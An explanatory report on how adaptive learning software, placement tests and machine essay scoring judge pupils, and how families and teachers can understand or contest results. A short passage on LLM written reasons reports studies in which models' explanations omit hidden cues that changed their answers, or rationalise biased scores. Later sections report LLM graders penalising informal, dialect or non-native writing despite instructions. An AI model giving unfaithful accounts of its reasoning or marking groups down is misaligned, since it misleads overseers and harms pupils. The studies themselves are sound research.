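Its output also means something different. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) applied the same thresholds to six models, using practice records from four public collections. The table shows three of the models on ASSISTments records from American middle school pupils. The accuracy column gives the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

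| Model | Accuracy | Cases that reach a 0.80 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 0.57 | 89% |
| Logistic model (a weighted count of successes and failures) | 0.71 | 33% |
| Deep knowledge tracing (neural) | 0.75 | 11% |

*Each case is one pupil practising one skill. Figures from Meng and colleagues.*

Most of the gap between 89% and 11% arises because the models estimate different things, not because they disagree about which pupils know the skill. The Bayesian model estimates the probability that a pupil has mastered the skill, while the neural model estimates the probability that her next answer will be right. With slip at 0.1, even a pupil who knew the skill would answer correctly only 90% of the time. A perfect predictor's estimate for her would therefore never reach a threshold of 0.95, and she would practise for ever. If a company replaced the Bayesian model with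 the neural one in a software update and kept the same threshold, many children would stop moving on, although their knowledge had not changed.

The Bayesian results show why a method shouldn't be trusted just because it is easy to inspect. In the cases that reached the threshold, pupils had needed an average of only 1.4 attempts, and the model's predictions were barely better than chance. But schools may not have to choose between accuracy and clarity. In *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing*, Pavlik and Eglington used a computer search to build simple logistic models that predicted better than deep knowledge tracing. Meng and colleagues tested a more basic logistic model. It was less accurate than all four neural models on three of the collections, but on the fourth only deep knowledge tracing was more accurate.

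### LLM tutors that recommend tasks

An LLM can recommend a task and give its reasons in plain English, but the reasons may sound sensible even when the task is unsuitable. An LLM tutor used on its own also keeps no lasting record of what a pupil has mastered (*AI-Enabled Serious Games*, 2026), so a teacher who doubts a recommendation has no stored estimate to check it against.

Steiner and Hochweber (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, tested how well LLMs choose a pupil's next task. They used 23 tasks on linear functions from Swiss secondary schools, split into four topics, and existing maps of which tasks pupils must master before others. From these they worked out all 50 possible combinations of mastered tasks and the correct next steps for each, which were any unmastered tasks whose prerequisites the pupil had mastered. They then told six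 recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google which tasks a pupil had mastered, and asked for all the suitable next ones.

| Information in the prompt | Completely correct lists |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tasks | 61.3% |
| Descriptions, with a request to work out the prerequisites first | 62.8% |
| Descriptions and the actual prerequisites | 96.3% |
| Descriptions and every possible combination of mastered tasks | 98.2% |

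*Figures from Steiner and Hochweber.*

The marking was strict, since a list that left out one of several suitable tasks counted as wrong. Even so, when the models had only descriptions, on average about a fifth of the tasks they recommended didn't belong on the list. On tasks about the slope of a line, only 36% of the lists were completely correct. The models also didn't have to estimate what the pupil knew. In real tutoring software, mistakes in that estimate would add to these errors.

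The researchers gave each model every problem twice, with the tasks in a different order, and about one in seven pairs of lists differed. Some of that could be the ordinary randomness of LLMs, but either way two pupils with the same record could get different advice. Even the best results weaken the case for using such a tutor to choose the next steps, because once a school has the list of prerequisites, a few lines of ordinary code can find them without any mistakes, and a teacher can check them. An LLM could still explain the options to the pupil.

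Some designs combine several models. *Learning to Prompt* (2026) describes a high-school tutor in which one model chooses a teaching style for the subject and topic, and an LLM then holds the conversation. Pupils often skip the exercises afterwards, so the developers have another LLM rate conversations on 14 criteria and use its ratings to train the model that chooses the style. To find out why a pupil got a particular kind of lesson, someone would have to examine all three models.

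### How a score becomes a placement

Schools also use adaptive tests to place pupils. Many American schools use i-Ready Diagnostic, a reading and maths test made by Curriculum Associates. The software converts a pupil's answers into a score, then looks up that score in a table for her school grade to find her placement, such as one grade level below her own. More than 100 teachers helped set the cutoff scores between placements.

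A child's placement can depend on the date and on which report the teacher opens. Curriculum Associates (2022) offers a five-level set of placements that stays the same all year and a three-level set that changes with the time of year.

States add their own cut-offs. The Colorado Department of Education's *SRD Screening using i-Ready* (2024) gives the reading scores that identify a "significant reading deficiency". For third grade, when most children are eight or nine, the cut-off was 474 in autumn, 487 in winter and 500 in spring. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *2024-2025 Reading Diagnostic Scoring Information* (2025) gives 495 as the third-grade score for being "on track". A child who scored 485 in autumn would therefore be above Colorado's cut-off but below Ohio's. The two results are consistent, because a child can be behind without having a serious deficiency. But a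 parent who hears only the label wouldn't know which standard the school had used.

All test scores contain some error, because a child may sleep badly, guess well or happen to get questions that suit her. A test can therefore be reliable for most of a class but close to chance for the few children near the cut-off. On i-Ready's reading test, the standard error of the overall score averages about 10 points. Suppose a Colorado third-grader's true level in autumn is 484, 10 points above the cut-off of 474. If errors follow the usual bell curve, she has about a 16% chance of scoring below the cut-off and getting the label by mistake. At a true level of 479 the chance is 31%, and at 494 it is 2%.

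Scores for parts of the test are less certain than the overall score because they are based on fewer questions. In reading, their standard errors average between about 19 and 37 points, while Colorado's autumn cut-offs for second and third grade are only 55 points apart. These partial scores also come with placements, so a child could appear to be a year behind in vocabulary largely by chance.

Moving the cut-off changes which children are misclassified, but doesn't remove the errors. For a kindergarten maths screening, Curriculum Associates set the spring cut-off 12 points below the score for being on grade level. That is two standard errors, so a child who is just on grade level has about a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged. But a child whose true level is exactly at the cut-off is 12 points below grade level and has an even chance of scoring above the cut-off.

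If the school waits for two low scores before labelling a child, it makes fewer wrong labels because of bad luck. For the child at 484, the chance of a wrong label falls from 16% to about 3%, provided she keeps pace with the rising cut-off. But the same policy would miss more children who need help. A child whose true level is 10 points below the cut-off has a 16% chance of being missed if one low score is enough, and a 29% chance if two in a row are required.

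A test maker can also show the uncertainty in a result. Smarter Balanced provides tests for a group of US states. Its *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement* describes how some of its shorter tests report pupils as below, near or above the standard. "Near" means that the test can't determine whether the pupil meets the standard and that the teacher should look at other work. In Leah's case, the school treated a score just below the algebra cut-off the same as one far below it.

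Outsiders can check only part of how the software decides. The cut-offs are public, but the Oregon Department of Education's *i-Ready Diagnostic*, a description of the test from about 2013, calls the technical manual confidential but available on request.

### How a wrong estimate can last

When software underestimates a pupil, it gives her easier work, which gives her fewer chances to show what she can do. According to the formula for adaptive tests, a pupil whose ability is three units above the difficulty of her questions will get 95% of them right, and each answer will provide less than a fifth of the information that an answer to a well-matched question would.

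A system that adapts freely should recover from underestimating a pupil, because a run of correct answers raises its estimate and brings harder questions. Sam needed only one more correct answer. An underestimate is harder to correct when the software sends a pupil back a whole unit, as it did with Leah. If it treats skills as independent, her correct answers on last year's fractions don't raise its estimates for this year's. With 20 skills in the old unit and four questions on each, she would have to answer 80 questions before seeing one that could show the software had underestimated her. Designers could shorten this delay by occasionally including a question from the current year.

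Overestimates of a pupil's skill can last even longer. Once a program records a skill as mastered, it may stop testing it, and if its model doesn't account for forgetting, nothing in the model triggers a review. The pupil then moves on to harder topics without a skill those topics require.

When Corbett and Anderson first tested knowledge tracing, their model used the same settings for every pupil, so it suited the average one. Strong pupils got more practice than they needed. Weaker pupils got more practice than strong ones but still too little, and they did worse on the final test than the model had predicted.

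Doroudi and Brunskill measured this effect with simulated pupils, whose true knowledge they could see. Slow learners had a 5% chance of learning the skill on each question, and fast learners had a 30% chance. They fitted one Bayesian model to a mixture of the two, then ran 5,000 simulated pupils of each kind through it.

| Rule for moving on | Slow learners who moved on without the skill | Fast learners who moved on without the skill | Average unneeded questions |
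|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian estimate of 0.95 | 5.5% | 0.3% | about 5 |
| Three correct in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | about 4 |
| Five correct in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | about 10 |

*The last column covers pupils who did learn the skill. Figures from Doroudi and Brunskill.*

In the first simulation, pupils learned all at once, as the Bayesian model assumes. In a second simulation, pupils improved gradually, and the Bayesian rule did much worse. When they met its standard for mastery, slow learners had on average only a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly, compared with 60% for fast learners. Real children probably learn in both ways, so neither simulation shows how often the rule would fail in a real classroom.

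Raising the threshold means that fewer pupils move on before they know a skill, but more are held back after they have learned it. *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* tested a stricter rule on ALEKS, another maths program, and according to Meng and colleagues, it modestly improved how much students remembered. But Meng and colleagues' own analysis shows that weaker pupils wait longer under strict rules. In their most unequal comparison, pupils with the strongest earlier results reached the threshold 3.26 times as often as those with the weakest. Some of that gap is expected, since stronger pupils know more. The records can't show how much of it came from weaker pupils who knew the skill and were still waiting.

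The most direct test would be to place randomly chosen children too low and measure how long the software takes to detect the error, but few schools or parents would agree to that. Researchers therefore have good evidence of how lasting errors arise but weak evidence of how many children they affect.

### How often teachers step in

A teacher can override the software by moving a pupil herself. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) has the best figures on how often this happens, drawn from the records of 18 American high schools that used Cognitive Tutor Algebra I. Its maker, Carnegie Learning, also makes MATHia. The program divided the course into short sections and moved pupils on when they had mastered the skills in each. Teachers could move a pupil to another section at any time.

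Over two years, pupils worked on about 233,000 sections. Teachers moved pupils on before they had mastered a section in 1.3% of cases. The software did so in 13.8% of cases, because it had run out of questions. A teacher who assumed that all pupils in the later sections had mastered the earlier ones would have been wrong about many of them.

When teachers did override the software and move a pupil on early, they were seldom correcting its assessment of that child. In the second year, differences between schools accounted for 43% of the variation in these moves, and differences between pupils for only 1%. Some teachers moved a whole class on the same day, and many moves came in the months before state tests. In about 40% of cases, at least three-quarters of the class had already left the section, so the teacher may have been helping a pupil catch up. The records are well over a decade old,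 but they cover everyday use without extra support from the researchers. Israni and colleagues found signs that moving pupils early lowered their test scores, so a low rate of overrides isn't necessarily a failure of oversight.

Newer studies are much smaller. In *The role of teacher-AI collaboration in curriculum adaptivity*, de Mooij, Vermeire and colleagues followed Dutch primary teachers whose software suggested which maths lessons to repeat and which pupils needed them. Four teachers kept weekly diaries for 13 weeks, and their trust in the suggestions generally rose, most among those who had started with little. Some expected to check less as their trust grew. Two others let the software select pupils for extra practice but still compared its choices with their own. The diaries don't show whether the suggestions became more accurate, so the growing trust could have been justified or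 could have been automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Teachers seem more willing to depart from a recommendation when it is a suggestion for a lesson plan. *Teacher-centric educational recommender systems in K12 practice* (Bhatt, Verbert and Van Den Noortgate, 2025) examines a system in Flemish schools that proposed lessons and activities based on what a class had done. The teachers mostly built new lessons instead of adapting the suggested ones. They had to choose before anything reached their pupils, whereas a program like Leah's presents the next task unless somebody intervenes.

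Teachers also disagree with suppliers about how much the software should do. In a study covered by Education Week (2024), teachers said that companies and district leaders presented adaptive tools as a complete solution for managing learning, but that this didn't match their experience. Developers replied that teachers often used the tools too little for pupils to benefit. The researchers advised teachers to check the software's data against other information about their pupils. For Leah, a few of this year's fraction questions on paper would have been enough of a check.

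## What can children, parents and teachers find out about a result?

Different people hold different parts of the information about an automated result. The teacher or exam body knows whether software was involved, and the company that built the software knows how it works, but there may be nobody who knows exactly why a particular child's essay got a 3.

### Whether a machine was involved

When a teacher pastes an essay into an LLM, the only record may be the teacher's chat history, so pupils and parents depend on the teacher to tell them. An exam body can publish a general notice, as Texas does for its state tests (STAAR). According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), a scoring engine first marks every written answer in English, and people then mark at least a quarter of them. People mark all the answers in Spanish.

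A family can't learn from a general notice who marked a particular essay. In spring 2024, the scoring engine alone scored 72.2% of nearly 9.7 million answers in reading and language arts, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. (The agency reports that people scored 28.2%, so the figures total slightly more than 100%.) Each pupil's report shows the total points, a scale score and a performance level. There is nothing in the agency's description of these reports about whether a person read the essay.

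Assessment experts strongly agree that pupils should know when AI scores their work, according to Williamson. But researchers she cites expect test-takers who know about the software to focus on what it can measure, so telling pupils might encourage longer essays with longer words. Secrecy is a poor way to prevent this, because pupils with well-informed tutors would find out first.

Parents told Laird and colleagues that they wanted to be able to opt out of classroom AI tools, but they could do so only if somebody told them about the tools. Researchers have much less often asked families what they would want to know about a disputed mark.

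### What agencies and companies publish

The Texas report on spring 2024 is a good example of what a state can publish. It gives the engine's agreement with human markers for each question, the results by pupil group, and the rules for sending answers to a person. Some of these details could clear up a family's confusion. For example, an essay that gets 0 for ideas automatically gets 0 for grammar and spelling, so a child could spell every word correctly and still get no marks for it. The agency also retrained the engine during the test period and rescored every answer, so a description of the engine written before the tests would have been out of date.

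Such documents can be published after a system is already in use. Texas began using the engine in December 2023. The agency had announced the change that September, according to its letter *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses*, but Texas AFT, a teachers' union, complained afterwards that the state had made the change quietly and hadn't released a promised technical report. The agency later published the report. *Hybrid Scoring Resources Available* shows that it wrote to regional and district testing coordinators about the new documents, so parents would have had to hear about them from somebody else.

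That first technical report compared the engine's scores with human scores on the spring 2023 tests. According to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a leaflet from the regional school service centre ESC Region 13, the report checked results for five groups of pupils: male, female, Black, Hispanic or Latino, and white. Parents of a child with dyslexia would not have found a separate figure for pupils with dyslexia.

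Trade secrecy limits what anyone outside the company can learn. The Gatesville Messenger's *Texas will use computers to grade written answers on STAAR exams* reported that Texas has named the kinds of features its engine uses, including spelling, syntax, paragraphing and measures of meaning. But a teacher can't learn from this list how much each feature counts. Williamson notes that companies are unwilling to disclose proprietary details of their models, even for feature-based engines that experts could explain.

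A school district could demand more in its contract, but according to the Federation of American Scientists memo, many districts lack the capacity to negotiate terms that protect them. A contract may not be enough for a prompted LLM, because the school's supplier often rents the model from another company and can't list the text it was trained on.

Publishing the whole formula, as England's exams regulator did for the 2020 grades, still doesn't tell a family what happened to one child's work.

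### Feature weights and SHAP

For a feature-based engine, the calculation can serve as the explanation. The invented formula that gave Leah a 3 counted only words and spelling errors, and it fully and accurately explains her score. It also implies that she could have gained a point by adding 100 words about anything. An explanation can therefore be faithful, meaning that it describes how the software reached the score, and still be bad advice.

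A neural network has no such readable calculation, so researchers work backwards from its scores. Saliency methods estimate how much each word, sentence or feature contributed to a result. SHAP, one of the most widely used, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a shared payment among the players who earned it.

Suppose a neural network also gives Leah's essay a 3, and a researcher wants to know how much two of the essay's sentences contributed to that score. The researcher removes them, separately and together, and uses the network to score what is left each time.

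| Which of the two sentences remain | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Accident statistic only | 1 |
| Conclusion only | 2 |
| Both | 3 |

SHAP averages the points each sentence adds over every order in which the sentences could go back in. If the statistic goes in first, it adds nothing, and the conclusion then adds 2 points. If the conclusion goes in first, each sentence adds 1. The averages are 0.5 points for the statistic and 1.5 for the conclusion, which together account for the rise from 1 to 3. An essay of 20 sentences has more than a million combinations of sentences, so the software tries only a sample. Many of them are texts that no pupil would write, and the network may treat them differently from real essays.

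SHAP can also mislead when researchers apply it to a simpler stand-in model instead of the network itself. Hemenway and Wolfe, of the testing company Pearson and the University of Iowa, show how in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026). They used about 12,700 essays on each of three questions, written by pupils in grades 6 and 8. For each question, they trained one network to score expression and another to score conventions (grammar, spelling and punctuation). The networks agreed well with human markers, with a QWK between about 0.78 and 0.89. The researchers then built stand-in models that predicted each network's scores from 61 measurable features.

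When the researchers sorted the features into six groups that a teacher would recognise, such as vocabulary and grammar, the stand-ins reproduced only 33% to 57% of the variation in the networks' scores. A more complicated stand-in, which used the features separately, reproduced 81% to 95% but was harder to read.

The researchers applied SHAP to the better stand-ins and compared the 15 most important features with the rubric. Features that matched the rubric accounted for 90% to 95% of the importance for expression, but only 12% to 18% for conventions. The most important feature for both was a measure that combined the overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. The conventions networks may have been rewarding long, connected essays instead of correct ones. But the study's counts of grammar errors were crude, and a single researcher decided which features matched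 the rubric, so the mismatch could come from the explanation rather than the networks. Pearson didn't use these networks to grade pupils.

Feature names can also be misleading. In the same study, a feature labelled as average word frequency was calculated entirely from word length. A pupil could therefore be told that her vocabulary was too common when the system had found only that her words were short.

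To test whether an explanation identifies the text that affected a score, researchers can delete that text and see whether the score changes. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, did this with transcripts of elementary maths lessons. The models rated the quality of teachers' feedback from 1 to 7 rather than grading pupils' work, but the method would be the same for essays. The researchers used SHAP to find the ten sentences that most influenced models trained on human scores, and asked nine LLMs to list the ten sentences that mattered most. On average, an LLM's list shared only one or two sentences with the SHAP list.

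Deleting the ten sentences SHAP selected changed the score of the most sensitive trained model by about a third of a point. The paper concludes that SHAP is more faithful than the LLMs' choices, which had smaller and less consistent effects overall, although the largest effect came from one LLM's own list. This result is of limited use because SHAP can accurately describe a model that has learned very little, and the best trained model's average error was the same as if it had given every lesson one score.

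Williamson cites a 2024 review by assessment researchers who found that saliency methods could not yet explain AI marks satisfactorily.

### An LLM's written reasons

An LLM can write a comment on Leah's essay that reads like a teacher's, but the comment may not describe how the LLM arrived at the score.

Some systems are designed to justify a score only after producing it, such as the small model described in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025), which learned from justifications that a larger LLM wrote. Asking for the reasons first, as Karjus and colleagues did, may help, but a model can still leave out what influenced it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews experiments outside education in which researchers gave LLMs hidden cues. In a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, the correct answer to every example question was option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new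 questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In later experiments, newer reasoning models also often failed to mention hints that had clearly changed their answers.

A grading model could do the same with a pupil's name or dialect. According to research Williamson cites, when GPT-4 marks essays, the reasons it gives may rationalise a score that depended on something biased. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compares models' reasons with those of human markers. This can show how similar the two are, but a model could give exactly the reasons a good marker would and still have scored the essay on its length.

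Separate scores for grammar, vocabulary and so on may not come from separate judgements, so they may explain less about a result than they appear to. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) examined 25 small open-weight LLMs as they scored answers from a Taiwanese English test for university students. The researchers had another LLM worsen good answers in one respect each, such as grammar. They compared a model's internal activity on the good and worsened versions to find a pattern associated with each respect. They then strengthened one pattern at a time while the model scored a worsened answer.

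If the model had judged grammar separately, strengthening the grammar pattern should have done far more for an answer with bad grammar than strengthening the vocabulary pattern. The advantage was only about 2% of the effect. The researchers detected no advantage in any of ten comparisons among the criteria they could measure reliably. The models' scores seemed to reflect overall quality, rising or falling together. Human markers show a similar halo effect. Larger models trained to follow instructions might do better, but until somebody tests them, a school shouldn't assume that an LLM's grammar score measures grammar specifically.

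Leah could still make good use of the LLM's comments. If one of them is that she ignored the shopkeepers' objections, she can reread her essay to check, regardless of how the model reached its score. Her teacher can also test whether the omission affected the score by adding a reply to the shopkeepers and resubmitting the essay several times. If the score doesn't rise, the missing reply probably wasn't what kept it low.

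Teachers may accept whichever explanation sounds right to them. In *Trusting the Explainers* (2022), university educators saw competing software explanations of why students passed or failed. The study concludes that they trusted the explanations that fitted their existing beliefs, but the evidence is mixed. The factors they had named beforehand matched their preferred explanation in only 26% of cases.

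### What a useful explanation looks like

Suppose Sam, who is 12, writes an essay arguing that school should start later. A scoring engine marks it on a five-point scale like the one in Texas, with three points for ideas and two for conventions. His family could receive this:

> Writing: 3 out of 5.

Or they could receive this:

> You got 3 out of 5, with 2 out of 3 for ideas and 1 out of 2 for spelling, punctuation and grammar. A computer program gave these scores. Ms Ortiz read your essay and wrote the comments that follow, but she has not changed the scores. You gave two good reasons. To get the third point for ideas, you needed to explain one of them fully. You wrote that later buses "would be better for everyone" but didn't say why. In your second paragraph, three sentences run together without full stops. The program's score for spelling, punctuation and grammar was borderline between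 1 and 2. If you think we missed something, you or your parents can write to Ms Ortiz by 14 May. Another teacher will then mark the essay without seeing the first score.

If Sam and his mother see only the score, he can try harder next time and she can say that 3 seems low. If they also see the explanation, he knows to finish the argument about the buses. If he already did that in his last paragraph, his mother can point to the sentence. She also knows that no person chose the score, that part of it was a close call, and whom to contact.

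Ms Ortiz's comments are her comparison of the essay with the rubric, and she doesn't claim to explain the program's reasoning, which nobody knows. The explanation's statement of uncertainty is based on the confidence value, the engine's estimate of how likely its score is to match a human's. The Texas engine calculates such values, and the agency notes that low ones often belong to answers on the border between two scores.

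Sapkota and Murshed suggest giving teachers and students different versions of the explanation. The teacher would see detailed reasons, evidence from the rubric, the confidence value and possible alternative scores. The student would get a shorter version that focuses on learning and leaves out the grading deliberations. This makes sense for a pupil who wants to improve. But for a family that wants to object to the result, the alternative scores and the confidence value are among the most useful details, and only the teacher would see them.

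Writing to every pupil in this way takes up time that schools hoped the software would save. It would take less time to give everyone the first paragraph and the contact details, and have a teacher write the rest for those who ask. In Texas, parents concerned about a score have to go through their district, which can request a rescore for a fee. The state waives the fee if the score changes. A family that has seen only the total score has to decide whether to risk the fee.

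### Learner models that pupils can open

An adaptive learning system keeps an estimate of what a pupil knows, and the company could easily show it to her. An open learner model does this, usually with a bar for each skill. Some versions let her dispute the estimate, for example by asking for a question she can answer to prove it wrong.

Sam's program held him back after two correct answers. An open model could have shown him that he needed only one more to move on. It wouldn't have shown him the setting for lucky guesses, which was why Leah moved on before him. A line saying that Leah had spent the spring on last year's fractions would have given her parents the fact missing from the letter about algebra.

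Trials in schools give modest support to the idea that showing pupils a program's estimates of their skills helps them learn. *Enhancing Learning Outcomes through Self-Regulated Learning Support with an Open Learner Model* (Long and Aleven, 2017) reports two classroom experiments with 302 pupils in grades 7 and 8, who used a program that taught equations. In the first experiment, pupils who could see their estimates learned more. The second, larger experiment found no overall benefit, but pupils who could see their estimates learned more if they also had some say over which problems to work on. This may be because an estimate is more useful to a pupil who can act on it.

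In *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models* (Kerly and Bull, 2008), British primary pupils discussed the software's estimates of their knowledge with a simple chatbot. They became better at judging their own knowledge than children who could only look at the estimates. Neither study measured how often pupils' objections corrected the software's mistakes. Some children would presumably argue their way out of practice they needed, so a few test questions are a better way to settle a dispute than relying on the child's opinion or the program's estimate.

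### Are machines held to a stricter standard than people?

Human markers can't fully explain themselves either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people often demand fuller explanations from software than from each other. People accept an examiner's everyday reasons, such as that the argument was thin, without asking what happened in her brain, even though psychologists have long known that such reasons can be incomplete or wrong. On this view, software that can give the same kind of reasons shouldn't be rejected just because its inner workings are obscure.

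A recent study of marking, *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026), seems to support the comparison. It analysed 400 sets of marks and comments that ten tutors gave to 100 essays by secondary pupils. The tutors scored ten criteria and highlighted passages as evidence, and the researchers used a formula to reconstruct each overall mark from these parts. Removing a whole criterion could change the result a great deal, but removing highlighted passages hardly changed it. The researchers suggest that tutors may choose their evidence after deciding on the mark.

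But the formula gives a criterion the same value whether the tutor highlighted one passage or five. Removing one of several passages could not have changed the result, so we can learn little from this finding about how the tutors thought. Their individual habits did matter, since differences between tutors accounted for about 7% of the variation in marks.

Jocelyn Maclure (2021), in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason*, accepts that human minds are opaque but rejects the conclusion that opaque AI is therefore acceptable. That argument compares a machine with a person thinking alone, whereas people make important public decisions within institutions designed to make up for the weaknesses of individual minds. In marking, for example, examiners train on the same sample answers, supervisors check their work, and a pupil can appeal to somebody who has to give reasons. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking*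 (2026) similarly describes qualifications as a social contract that breaks down if the evidence for a mark is unreliable or missing. England's rules don't allow AI to be the only marker.

Exam bodies can apply some of these protections to machine scoring. Texas trains its scoring engine on answers that people have scored, monitors it daily and has a person do any rescoring. Some researchers would accept that kind of assurance along with partial explanations. Williamson describes a 2022 proposal by Ferrara and Qunbar to accept machine scores if they are at least as accurate as human ones and a significant portion of the features behind them is both explainable and relevant to what the test measures. Under that rule, the expression scores in Hemenway and Wolfe's study might pass, but the conventions scores would need much better evidence.

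How much explanation a grading program should provide depends partly on what somebody wants to do with it. A teacher who re-marks Sam's essay can defend or change his score without knowing why the program gave it. But somebody checking whether the program has made the same mistake with thousands of other children needs to know what in the essay affected the score.

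## Which children are most likely to be misjudged?

A grading program can repeat the same error on every similar essay, so the children most at risk are those whose English differs visibly from the polished prose that usually earns high marks. They include pupils who are still learning English, speak a dialect, write informally or struggle with spelling. The penalty was too small to notice in some tests and nearly two points out of ten in others.

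### How a program comes to mark a group down

If markers give essays in dialect half a point less than equally good essays in standard English, an engine trained on their scores will do the same and still look accurate. *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024) notes that a gap between groups in human scores may reflect bias or a real difference in writing, and that the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

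An engine may also do badly on a kind of writing that was rare in its training data. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, tested this with short answers from California's eighth-grade science test, where about 15% of pupils were English learners. They trained the same type of neural network on four sets of answers: the natural mix of pupils, equal numbers from both groups, only English learners, and no English learners. When a question had about 1,000 or more answers from English learners, the choice of training set made no significant difference.

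The choice did matter when a question had only about 200 such answers. Median accuracy was 76% with the natural mix, 74% with no English learners and 54% with English learners only. The last engine also shrank the gap between the two groups' average scores from 0.49 points to 0.14, on a scale of 0 to 2, but the smaller gap didn't make it fairer, because it got nearly half the answers wrong. The results are reassuring about short science answers, though the accuracy figures cover all pupils together and could hide lower accuracy among the 15%.

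Developers can try to fill such gaps with artificial essays. In a study for ETS, *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li found that adding LLM-written essays for under-represented groups to the training data could reduce bias.

Features used as proxies for quality can also disadvantage particular children. In *A Latent Dirichlet Allocation approach to understanding students’ perceptions*, a study of comments about the writing program MI Write, one student complained that the program lowered the score because of the characters' names. If the student was right, a child who writes about relatives whose names the program doesn't recognise would lose marks.

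### The standardised mean difference

To check whether a machine is harsher than people on a particular group, researchers often use the standardised mean difference (SMD). Ormerod (2025), in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, gives the formula:

SMD = (average machine score − average human score) ÷ √[(machine SD² + human SD²) ÷ 2]

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread. A negative SMD means the machine gave the group lower scores than people did. Kwako and Ormerod give 0.15 as the usual limit for an engine as a whole.

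Suppose an engine marks 1,000 essays on a scale from 1 to 6. It matches the human score on 700, marks 150 one point too high and marks 150 one point too low. Twenty of the pupils speak Somali at home, and the engine matches the human score for all of them. Then a faulty update takes a point off each of those 20 essays. The human and engine scores each have a standard deviation of about 1.1.

| | Before the update | After the update |
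|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement, all pupils | 70% | 68% |
| QWK, all pupils | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| SMD, all pupils | 0 | −0.02 |
| SMD, the 20 Somali speakers | 0 | −0.91 |

An exam body that looked only at the first three rows would see nothing wrong. But figures for small groups are also unreliable. With 20 pupils and the engine's usual error rate, a perfectly fair engine would have an SMD beyond 0.15 about 15% of the time by chance. If the human markers were biased against these pupils, an SMD of 0 would mean only that the engine was equally biased.

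Kwako and Ormerod, who work for the testing company Cambium Assessment, applied a related check to a neural network trained on PERSUADE, a public collection of about 25,000 argumentative essays by US pupils in grades 6 to 12. They compared pupils who had received the same score from human graders.

| Comparison | Difference in machine scores (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Girls and boys | +0.06 |
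| Black and White pupils | −0.07 |
| Hispanic and White pupils | −0.06 |
| Asian and White pupils | +0.07 |
| Economically disadvantaged and other pupils | −0.10 |
| English learners and other pupils | −0.10 |
| Pupils with and without a disability | −0.07 |

*A minus sign means that the machine favoured the second group. Figures from Kwako and Ormerod.*

These differences are small, around a tenth of a point or less on the six-point scale. The researchers warn that they could still affect many children in a large exam, some of whom would miss a graduation requirement. They highlight the results for girls and Black pupils as statistically significant.

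Part of the pattern may come from comparing pupils who got the same human score. Any human score is partly luck, and a pupil from a lower-scoring group who gets a 4 is slightly more likely to have been lucky than one from a higher-scoring group. Even a machine that judged every essay perfectly would therefore appear to mark the lower-scoring group down.

Ormerod's later paper reports much larger SMDs on the same collection, including −0.59 for English learners and −0.51 for pupils with a disability. The two engines had nearly the same overall agreement with human markers, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. Ormerod calls the larger figures higher than expected. Until somebody reproduces them, the earlier figures are the safer guide.

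### Pupils learning English

A prompted LLM can detect clues to a pupil's first language from the writing alone. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o about 5,600 PERSUADE essays. In one session the model predicted whether each writer was a native English speaker, and in another it scored the essay.

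The model correctly guessed whether a writer was a native speaker about 82% of the time. Guessing "native" every time would have done better, because 90% of the writers were native speakers. The model clearly beat that rule on only one topic, distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. There it was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the rule.

When GPT-4o had correctly guessed a writer's language background, its average scoring error was about 0.2 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones; otherwise, the errors were about equal. This doesn't prove that the model penalised pupils because it recognised them, since essays with many signs of a second language are easier to recognise and may also be harder to score. Larger errors also don't always mean lower marks.

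Grading errors may also vary with an English learner's first language. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) used essays from TOEFL, an English test taken largely by university applicants, so its findings don't directly concern schoolchildren. Among essays that ETS had placed in the low band, an open-weight LLM placed 52% of those by speakers of European languages in a higher band, but only 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages. The bands are broad, so the European-language essays may have been somewhat better. But the result is a reason not to treat "English learners" as one group, since leniency towards some could cancel out harshness towards others in the average.

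### Informal language, dialect and spelling

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, March 2026) reports the largest penalties, from an experiment meant to change only the style of answers. The researchers wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in maths, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in informal language and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open-weight LLMs scored every version from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling or informal language.

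| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

*Figures from Jadhav and colleagues.*

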